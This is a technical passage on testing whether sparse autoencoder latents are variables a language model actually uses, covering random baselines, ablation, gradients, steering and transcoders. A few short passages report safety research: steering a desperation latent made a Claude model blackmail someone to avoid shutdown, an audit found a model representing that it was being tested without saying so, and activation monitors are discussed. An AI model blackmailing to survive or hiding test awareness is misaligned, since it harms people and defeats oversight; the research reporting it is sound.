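The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but its value as a baseline depends on its directions staying essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues give two reasons to think they do. First, ordinary training looks similar early on. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their starting points. Second, they calculate that an arbitrary direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The soft-frozen dictionary therefore almost certainly can't contain the direction of a given model variable.

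This is right about exact matches, but a partial match is easy to reach. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its start can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6. Training can point that component in any direction perpendicular to the start, so the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any such direction. A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given target. In the $x^2$ network, a cosine of 0.57 with the readout direction was enough for $d_2$ to have a large effect on the output.

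Letting the decoder directions move even slightly seems to matter a lot. Allowing them to move to a cosine of 0.95 with their starting directions frees only a tenth of their squared length, but it raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. This closes most of the gap between random and learned directions, so the soft-frozen decoder is better understood as an SAE with noisy directions than as one that has learned nothing. The fully frozen decoder is the fairer baseline, and it does clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. On probing, however, it does at least as well as the soft-frozen decoders. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

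Neither decoder baseline is a hard test for interpretability scores, because both let the encoder learn. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the latent's label depends on that. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline here, and with it only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The score does drop when activation patterns are random, but that 30% still got labels that predicted their activity fairly well, even though their input weights were chosen at random.

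### Transformers with random weights

One can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token vectors |
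|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

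For each SAE, Heap and colleagues generated labels for 100 latents. A scoring model then used each label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that activate the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and randomised networks than between either and the control. For some of the smaller models, they also trained SAEs on ten times as much text and got similar results.

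An SAE can find latents for individual tokens even in a random network that has learned nothing, because each token has its own fixed vector and random layers preserve enough of it. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on the word "papers" for both academic papers and a driver's documents. In another randomised version, a latent in layer 28 was active on the fragment "lat" in both "latimes" and "superlativeness". Heap and colleagues also show with toy data that a small random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were.

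However, in the smaller models, such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

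Heap and colleagues separated trained and randomised networks more clearly by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomised networks activation stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This is evidence that SAEs find something produced by training, which Heap and colleagues don't dispute. But a wide spread doesn't show that later layers use a latent, since the frost latent would also be active on many words.

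In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relayed replies from interpretability researchers who thought the result was valid but partly due to the labelling pipeline. That is plausible, since a label that names one word can score as well as a label for an abstract concept.

### Different seeds, different latents

If latents were the network's variables, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that saw identical data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared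 if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared about 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

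Shared latents had better labels on average, but some unshared ones scored well too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE would not have known such a latent was possible.

The overlap depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, trained on GPT-2, found that more than 90% of latents were shared between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs, which penalise the size of the coefficients, than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the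 features that the model uses.

Keeping only the latents that are shared across training runs may discard some of the model's variables, because a dictionary too small to hold all of them can learn a different subset each time.

A latent shared across seeds may still be an artefact, because every SAE is trained on the same activations, and these include by-products of the computation. In the $x^2$ network, the four latents are nearly optimal for the SAE loss, so SAEs with different seeds would probably all learn something close to them. Every latent would then count as shared, even though no SAE had learned the readout direction. ReLU SAEs are more stable across seeds, but that doesn't make them more faithful, because their penalty favors one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

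Retraining the network itself is a different test. It helped identify interference weights, but it would not remove the by-products of $x^2$, because any small ReLU network would produce them.

### Different sizes, different latents

Dictionary size also changes which latents an SAE finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Its first method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already had, and it can replace the old latents instead of being added to them.

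In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". This could simply mean that small dictionaries are incomplete. A bigger problem is that some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues examined these combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.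 The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

Training a larger dictionary on GPT-2 Small doesn't change the network, so the switch from separate latents to combinations comes from the method. This doesn't show whether the network itself uses separate variables or combinations. GPT-2 might retrieve facts about Einstein from one variable, or it might read "scientist" and "Germany" separately, and the decoder directions would be the same in both cases. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain information that its listed parts don't capture.

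### Attempts at better screening

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to judge individual latents instead of whole dictionaries. Anyone who compares thousands of latents with a property of a text will find some that match it by luck. To account for this, Enkhbayar gives each latent a *knockoff*, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the property. A classifier then receives all the latents and knockoffs, and a latent passes if its weight is clearly larger than its knockoff's. The number of knockoffs that outweigh their originals by the same margin estimates how many latents passed by luck.

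Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 latents passed. The guarantee depends on a good model of the latents' distribution, and Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, although SAE coefficients are never negative and are often exactly zero.

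The method can reduce false claims that a latent is related to sentiment. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for dates should fail a test about sentiment even if the model uses it constantly. Enkhbayar also treats latents that lose to their knockoffs as misleading, but the method relies on irrelevant latents losing about half the time. Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses a latent either, because the test measures only statistical association, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. If the sentences were labeled by whether they mention frost, the frost latent would pass.

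*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) returns people to the labelling process with a tool that shows a latent's activating examples next to labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours on a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 16,384 latents. Each fully diagnosed between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of the latents were classed as well explained. The most common failure was a latent whose examples shared no pattern.

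Scores alone rarely caught this failure. Kim and colleagues prepared reference judgments for 233 latents. Of the latents judged to have no pattern, a rule based on the scores identified 10% and passed 58% as well explained, while the researchers' sessions identified 67% to 87%. But on an overall accuracy measure that gives each type of diagnosis equal weight, the individual sessions reached only 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the scores alone. Combining all three sessions raised this to 0.62. One of the tool's developers also made the reference judgments with help from a language model, so they are not independent. The percentages for the whole dictionary are therefore rough.

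DECODE can detect some artefacts of the dictionary method. One latent was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each latent's label looked fine on its own, and the arbitrary gap appeared only when a researcher compared the two. DECODE finds such pairs by looking for latents with similar directions, but it has no access to what later layers use, so it would class the frost latent as well explained.

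## Tests of what the model does with a latent

A researcher has to look at the weights that come after a latent, or change the activations and measure the effect on the output, to tell an artefact such as the frost latent from a quantity the model uses. Each of the five tests below does one or the other. Each can also give a false alarm, where a model variable looks like an artefact, or a false pass, where an artefact looks like a model variable.

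None of these tests finds model variables directly. A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argued that such tests would still be useful. If researchers could reliably sort latents after finding them, they could try many methods of finding features and keep the ones whose latents pass the tests.

### Projecting a latent onto later weights

The cheapest test needs no text. It multiplies a latent's vectors by weights elsewhere in the model and looks at which products are large. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied it to SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treat a latent as a pair of vectors: the encoder weights $v_i$, which determine when it is active, and the direction $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. Each token in the vocabulary then gets two scores:

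$$\text{input score} = W_E\,v_i \qquad\qquad \text{output score} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The rows of $W_E$ are the vectors the model assigns to tokens, so the input score is high for tokens that tend to activate the latent. After a normalisation step, $W_U$ converts the final residual stream into logits, so the output score is high for tokens that the latent promotes. Liu and Deng count a latent as tied to tokens if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and a few of the top 100 have much higher scores than the rest.

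Averaged over layers, 24% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B pass on the output score, compared with 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. In the Gemma models, half of the latents pass with thresholds at the 25th percentile, and a tenth pass with thresholds at the 75th. The pattern across layers depends less on the thresholds. In Gemma, the pass rate is high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, while in Llama it climbs from near zero to over 50%.

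They checked the result by ablation, which means setting a latent's coefficient to zero. They paired each latent that passed with one from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a direction of about the same length and was active on the same token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the latent that passed changed the score of its top token by more than removing its partner did. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the latents that passed and from 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners.

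This comparison favors the latents that passed, because there is no particular reason to expect a partner to affect another latent's top token. The change in the whole output distribution is a fairer measure, and the gap there was also large (a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, against 0.0001 to 0.005). But Liu and Deng ran the test on the text that activates the passing latent most strongly, where its partner only had to be active. Some of the gap may arise because removing the passing latent probably removed a longer vector, even though the two directions have the same length.

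An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and a token attends more strongly to another when its query has a larger dot product with the other's key. Liu and Deng also multiply each latent's direction by the next layer's query and key weights to simulate the attention between every pair of latents. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten latents receive over 95% of its attention. Query specialists make up 54% of the latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama. When Liu and Deng compared query specialists with matched latents, ablating the specialist changed its head's attention more in at least 93% of pairs in every layer tested.

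A latent shows a mismatch if its projections are weak everywhere or if they conflict with its label. The "both true" latent from the two-neuron network has weak projections because its direction is perpendicular to the output weights. A conflict with the label would occur if the temperature circuit's result raised the scores of words for discomfort. The latents "freezing weather" and "hot weather" would then both promote those words instead of words about weather.

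False alarms are common because the token test selects latents tied to particular tokens, and a model can use a quantity, such as the length of the current line, that isn't associated with any set of similar words. The attention test detects some of these latents, but it misses those used only by an MLP layer or by attention two layers later. Liu and Deng also warn that a large dictionary may split one quantity among several latents with weaker scores. Their derivation uses latents that point the same way and differ only in length, a difference that the normalisation step would remove. But splitting does weaken latents that point in different directions, as in the four-neuron $x^2$ network.

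Partial overlap also causes false passes, because $d_2$ still projects strongly onto anything that reads $x^2$. Interference weights can put unrelated tokens at the top of a latent's token list.

One can also project a latent onto later latents instead of tokens. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents that are active on "green" when a Claude model answers a question about the colour of grass. The two have similar top-activating examples and promote similar tokens, but only one of them changes the answer when suppressed. Goel and colleagues list the later latents that each one connects to, using virtual weights corrected for how often the earlier and later latents are active together. The latent that changes the answer connects to latents for colour names in several languages, and the other connects to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web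 pages.

To test whether this helps in general, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar latents and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. A score of 0 means Opus always ranked the right latent first, and guessing gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with top-activating examples alone. Adding the promoted tokens barely helped (0.446), adding the later latents instead helped more (0.381), and giving it everything worked best (0.355). Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

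### Comparing a cluster's span with the gradients

A single latent's projection can't show that the latent shares a variable with others. Detecting this requires a cluster of latents and the gradients of later quantities with respect to the layer's activations. The span of the cluster is the set of all vectors that its latents can add up to. If the gradients cover fewer dimensions of that span than it has, the later quantities don't depend on the rest of the span.

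Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the cluster, and let $g$ be a gradient on one input. The calculation is an uncentred PCA of the gradients, restricted to the cluster:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\top g\,g^\top Q\,\big]$$

The number of large eigenvalues of $M$ is the number of directions in the cluster that later layers respond to. In the four-neuron network, the latents span all four dimensions, but every gradient is a multiple of $w$. $M$ therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the readout direction. Later layers respond only to the part of each latent along this direction, which accounts for 10% of the squared length of $d_1$ and $d_{-1}$ and 32% of the squared length of $d_2$ and $d_{-2}$.

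The result depends on which later quantities one differentiates. The training loss gives only one gradient per input, and that gradient misses anything the model computes but doesn't use to predict the next token. The Local Interaction Basis differentiates the next layer's features instead. Nobody seems to have compared the spans of these gradients for clusters of SAE latents in a language model.

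Gradient tests can wrongly suggest that a model does not use a latent when later units are off. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x^2 + y - 5)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$ and $y = 0$, although a larger $x^2$ would switch it on. If every sampled input has $y = 0$ and $x$ between $-2$ and 2, the gradient is always zero, so the neuron appears not to depend on $x^2$.

False passes come from noise, which can fill the whole span. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had this problem with a method that averages Jacobians over many token positions to read out what a model represents at a middle layer. Very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the average. They got better readouts by sorting the activations into clusters, fitting a Jacobian to each, and learning weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Circuits that share neurons have a similar effect,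 since each reads its own direction among those neurons. Using only inputs on which the cluster is active helps, because most later units in other circuits will then be off and contribute no gradient.

The test also can't detect latents that divide a space wrongly if later units read the whole space. For example, the latents "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" span three dimensions. Later units that read colour and shape respond to all three dimensions, so the span of the latents matches the span those units read, even though none of the latents is a variable the model uses.

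### Moving within a cluster, across the readout direction

Gradients describe only small changes. To check that later layers do not use a direction, one can change the activation along it by a realistic amount and run the rest of the network. One takes an activation on which the cluster is active and adds a vector that lies in the cluster's span but is perpendicular to the readout directions estimated from the gradients. One then compares the resulting change in the output with the change produced by moving the original activation the same distance along a readout direction.

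At $x = 2$, the four-neuron network has the activation vector $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ and outputs 4. Adding $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ gives $(3, -1, 1, 0)$, and the output is still $3 - 1 + 2 = 4$. A move of the same length along $w$ would raise the output by 4.47. If the latents were model variables, the first move should also have changed the output, because it makes the dictionary's encoder activate $d_1$ ("$x$ is about 1").

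The experimenter has to add the vector directly to the activation, without passing the result through the dictionary. The dictionary can't produce the $-1$, so it reconstructs $(3, -1, 1, 0)$ as $(3, 0, 1, 0)$. The output then rises to 5, and the network appears to use a direction it doesn't read.

A ReLU layer cannot produce a value of $-1$, but swapping two latents avoids this problem. Moving the coefficient of 2.24 from $d_2$ to $d_{-2}$ changes the activation to $(0, 2, 0, 1)$, which is exactly what the network produces at $x = -2$. The label changes from "about 2" to "about −2", and the output stays at 4. In a language model, one could look for pairs of real inputs whose activations differ within the cluster mostly in directions perpendicular to the readout directions, and exchange only the cluster's part of the activation.

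Swaps can also reveal combined latents if one measures each later unit separately. Replacing "blue square" with "blue circle" changes every unit that depends on shape but none that depends only on colour. A unit that responded specifically to blue squares would change in this swap and also in one between "blue square" and "red square".

A false alarm occurs when the model uses the difference between the two latents, but not on the inputs tested. For example, a model might use whether a temperature is above or below zero only when someone asks what to wear. On all other prompts, replacing the frost latent with the heat latent would leave the output unchanged, and both latents would look like artefacts.

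False passes occur because a move can affect more than the cluster. In the 40,000-neuron layer, each neuron serves 20 functions, so a move that has no effect on one circuit still changes the values that others receive. Language models also normalise the residual stream before each layer, so lengthening the vector in any direction slightly shrinks its components in other directions. A small change in the output therefore does not prove that the model uses the direction. The change should at least exceed that from a random move of the same length.

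### Ablating latents one at a time and together

The most common test of whether a model uses a latent is to ablate that latent alone. The result is easy to misread if several latents share a variable, so researchers should also ablate all of those latents together and compare the results.

At $x = 1.5$, the four-neuron network outputs 2.5, of which $d_1$ contributes 0.5 and $d_2$ contributes 2. Suppose that a later unit's response rises with this value up to 0.5 and then stays flat. Removing $d_1$ leaves 2 and removing $d_2$ leaves 0.5, so neither removal changes the unit's response. From these two ablations, the unit would seem to use neither latent, but removing both brings its response to zero. Now suppose that the unit instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 2)$, where $v$ is the network's output. Removing either latent takes its response from 0.5 to zero, and so does removing both, so the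 single effects add up to twice the joint effect. A discrepancy in either direction shows that the latents feed the same nonlinear step, so one can't read their importance from single ablations.

A test can also compare the effect of ablating a latent with the effect its label predicts. If "freezing weather" were a model variable, ablating it should make the model treat a cold passage as one that gives no information about cold. In the temperature circuit, the model would instead treat the passage as describing comfortable weather. Ablating "hot weather" in a passage about a heatwave would have the same effect.

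Ablating a latent sometimes has no effect at all. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages, so they knew which quantities generate the text. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and another is a fragment of English with a 60-word vocabulary. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. SAEs on the first of each model's two layers had latents that closely matched the grammar. One latent had a correlation of 0.97 with whether exactly one more expression would complete the string. The correlations for the adjective and adverb latents were 0.99 and above 0.99, respectively.

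Menon and colleagues then fixed these latents' values while the model generated text. They set the expression latent to zero, to its largest value and to minus its largest value on four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model generated the needed number every time. Fixing the adjective latent at eleven values across the same kind of range did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the number of grammatical sentences.

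The result is consistent with the latents being artefacts, but other latents could also have made up for the change. The adjective latent came from a dictionary that lets 128 latents be active at a time, for an activation vector of only 128 dimensions. Menon and colleagues changed one latent at a time, and the others could easily have carried the same information. This explanation is weaker for the expression latent, where at most 16 were active. It also doesn't explain well why large positive values did nothing, since pushing further along a direction that the model uses should have some effect. The method can detect effects, because fixing an adjective latent did change the mix of parts of speech when they trained SAEs with an extra term that rewards predictable effects on the output.

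Whether ablating a latent changes the output can also depend on the prompt. Suppressing the "green" latent did not change the model's answer about the colour of grass. But when Goel and colleagues asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested latents' labels by editing activations in GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". To change one part of what the model represents, such as a name or the order of the names, they removed one latent and added another. In one version, they chose the latents whose activity best matched the old and new values. In the other, they ignored the labels and chose the latents that brought the activation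 closest to the one for a sentence with that change. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as it does with the real activation from the changed sentence.

The best SAEs did about as well as a dictionary built with knowledge of the names and their order, especially when Makelov and colleagues chose latents without using the labels. So the SAEs often contained good latents for the edit, but the labels were a less reliable way to find them.

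They also point out that a dictionary could pass this test without separating anything. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping a single latent would replace the whole activation, and every edit would succeed. They therefore also measure how much of the activation an edit removes.

### Repeating the tests on other inputs

All these results apply to the inputs tested, and the dictionary was trained on a particular collection of text. Chughtai and Bushnaq report in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data, even though the model being studied stays the same. The last test therefore repeats the others for a latent or cluster on a kind of text that was rare or absent in the dictionary's training data.

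The four-neuron dictionary stops being exact outside the range from $-2$ to 2. At $x = 3$, the activation vector is $(3, 0, 2, 0)$ and the network outputs 7. The dictionary activates $d_2$ with a coefficient of 4.47 and rebuilds the vector as $(4, 0, 2, 0)$, which gives an output of 8. An exact reconstruction would need a coefficient of $-1$ on $d_1$, which the encoder's ReLU rules out. The readout direction gives the right output for every $x$ because it comes from the network's weights and not from a sample of its activations.

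A latent in a language model would show a mismatch if its label still described when it activates on new text, but its effect on the model disappeared or changed. If the latent activates on text unrelated to its label, the label was too narrow.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations poorly even if its latents match the model's variables. For example, one trained only on English would do badly on Korean because it would lack the variables the model uses only for Korean text. Makelov and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced GPT-2's activations on the sentences about Mary and John with reconstructions from SAEs trained on general web text. The model lost much of its ability to pick the right name, but SAEs trained on such sentences preserved that ability well. The general SAEs did worse because of a difference in coverage, which doesn't show that their latents were artefacts.

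False passes are at least as likely, because by-products come from the circuit rather than the text. The temperature circuit would produce the same patterns for frost in a novel as in a weather report, so the frost latent would keep both its label and its effect.

### Why successful steering is weak evidence

In steering, a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes as the label suggests. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post thought this was more or less enough to establish that the model uses a feature. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied by asking how one would tell a true feature of the model from a direction with a high cosine similarity to it. They agreed that steering gives some signal but considered it "not ambitious enough".

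The four-neuron network shows that a direction can steer the output without being very similar to the readout direction. A step of length one along $d_2$ raises the output by 1.79, and the same step along the readout direction raises it by 3.16. Steering with $d_2$ therefore works as well as steering with the readout direction if the steps are 1.77 times as long. A researcher who increases the strength until the output changes will not notice the difference.

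Steering is more informative when the label implies a prediction that could fail. If the label "$x$ is about 2" is right about what the network uses, adding 2.24 units of $d_2$ at $x = -2$ should push $x$ upwards, and the output should fall from 4 towards 0 as $x$ passes through zero. Instead, the activation becomes $(2, 2, 1, 1)$ and the output rises to 8.

Researchers can also use steering to compare latents. Goel and colleagues steered several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses. Increasing one of the latents made it blackmail, and increasing the others did not. This helps researchers decide which latent to investigate. It doesn't show that the model has a variable for desperation along that latent's direction, because a latent that only overlaps with the real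 variable would have had the same effect.

### Monitoring and mechanism

Whether an artefact matters depends on how it is used. A monitor only has to detect something reliably, so $d_{-1}$ and $d_{-2}$ would make a perfect alarm for negative inputs to the four-neuron network, although no later layer uses the sign. Editing requires the model variable, because someone who wants to change what the network does with $x^2$ has to change the value along $w$, and the four latents are an awkward way to do that. A causal claim, such as that a model gave some advice because it was about frost, also requires the model variable.

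A monitor still needs a latent that correlates with what it is meant to detect, and the correlation has to hold on the inputs the monitor will receive. An alarm for cold weather can use the frost latent, but an alarm meant to predict the temperature circuit's effects would miss every heatwave if it used the same latent. Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that latents without a clean causal relationship to the model's structure could mislead people even in monitoring.

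Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into such uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read their text may catch fewer problems. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

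The team also investigates why models misbehave, which requires causal claims, and its tools have the same weakness as SAEs in supporting them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. A description of the $x^2$ layer that mentioned the sign of $x$ would allow a better reconstruction than one that left it out, even though $x^2$ doesn't depend on the sign. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods, which makes sense given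 how the tool was trained.

### An order for the tests

Cost is one reason to start with the weights. Another consideration is that some results mean little without others. If removing a whole cluster changes nothing, then moving around inside it will probably change nothing either, and that wouldn't show that the latents share a variable. A sensible order is:

1. Project all the latents onto later weights, and group those with similar directions or similar effects. Keep the ones with weak projections, since the test has many false alarms.
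2. Ablate each cluster as a whole, on several kinds of prompt.
3. Where that has an effect, compare the cluster's span with the gradients.
4. Move and swap activations across the directions that the gradients pick out, with random moves as a control.
5. Ablate the latents singly and compare the effects with the labels.
6. Repeat the ablations and swaps on text unlike the dictionary's training data.

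The cluster ablation, the gradients and the moves permit these conclusions:

| Removing the cluster | Directions the gradients use | Moves across those directions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Any number | Not informative | The model doesn't need the cluster on these inputs. It may on others, or other latents may carry the same information |
| Effect | Fewer than the cluster spans | No effect | The cluster contains by-products, and the directions the gradients use are better candidates for model variables |
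| Effect | Fewer than the cluster spans | Effect | Either the gradients missed something or the moves disturbed other circuits, so there is no verdict yet |
| Effect | All that the cluster spans | No such moves exist | The cluster has no unread directions, but its latents may still be combinations like "blue square" |

In the last case, one has to decide from the single ablations and the swaps. A latent is a reasonable candidate for a model variable if removing it has the effect its label predicts and no later unit responds the same way when another latent is swapped in for it. If this also holds on new kinds of text, one can use the latent for edits and causal claims about such text. A latent that fails these tests can still be used in a monitor if someone has measured its error rate on the inputs the monitor will receive.

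## Dictionaries trained on what a layer computes

Projections, ablations and swaps check a dictionary after training. Researchers have also changed the training itself so that the loss depends on more than the activations at one point in the network. The loss for end-to-end SAEs includes the model's final output, and the loss for Jacobian SAEs includes the connections across an MLP layer. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations. This change of target removes some artefacts but allows others, because a transcoder can predict the output correctly through a different mechanism from the layer's.

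### Adding the model's output or a layer's connections

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suspected that ordinary SAEs learn more about the dataset than about the network. To train their end-to-end SAEs, they run the model's later layers on the reconstructed activation. Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of difference, between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones. They report that these SAEs explain more of the model's performance than standard ones, with fewer latents in total, fewer active at a time and no loss of interpretability.

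In the four-neuron $x^2$ network, training with this kind of loss would find the readout direction $w$. A single latent along $w$, with coefficient $w \cdot a/\|w\|$, gives the right output for every input. At $x = 2$ its coefficient is 1.26, compared with 2.24 for the SAE's latents. No other unit vector raises the output as much per unit of coefficient, so no other dictionary can produce the right output with a smaller penalty. The latent still reconstructs the activations poorly, but this loss doesn't penalise that.

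The change would not eliminate combined latents. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the latent "blue square" still gives them exactly the right values and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than "blue" and "square" together. If training matches only the final output, the later layers could also arrive at the same probabilities in a different way.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trains two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. The loss adds a penalty on the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents:

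$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Each SAE keeps $k$ latents active per token, so at most $k^2$ derivatives can be nonzero, which makes the penalty practical to compute. Training the pair took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian far sparser, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. A stronger penalty mainly damaged the output SAE.

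Jacobians were also sparser in trained transformers than in randomised ones, and the penalty helped more in the trained ones. This favors the method, because interpretability scores had largely failed to distinguish trained transformers from randomised ones. Neither SAE is trained on the activations of neurons inside the MLP, so unread directions in those activations can't become latents.

The penalty covers only latents active on the same token. Suppose the output SAE has one latent for blue and one for squares. With separate input latents for each, a blue square gives two derivatives of 1. With a single input latent for blue squares, it gives two derivatives of 0.71, so the penalty is lower. A penalty on the number of connections over the whole dataset would instead be lower for the separate latents.

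### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder by the following equations, where $x$ is the input to an MLP layer:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}) \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

A latent's encoder vector lies in the layer's input space and its decoder vector in the output space. The transcoder is an MLP too, but much wider and with few active units.

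Researchers built transcoders mainly to trace computations through MLP layers. An SAE latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it through many neurons, each of which may be on or off, so the size of the effect depends on the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates the later latent, but not whether Polish surnames always do so or whether English surnames do too.

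A transcoder replaces the layer's nonlinear step. The direct contribution of one of its latents to a latent in a later layer is then the earlier latent's value times a virtual weight, which is the same for every input.

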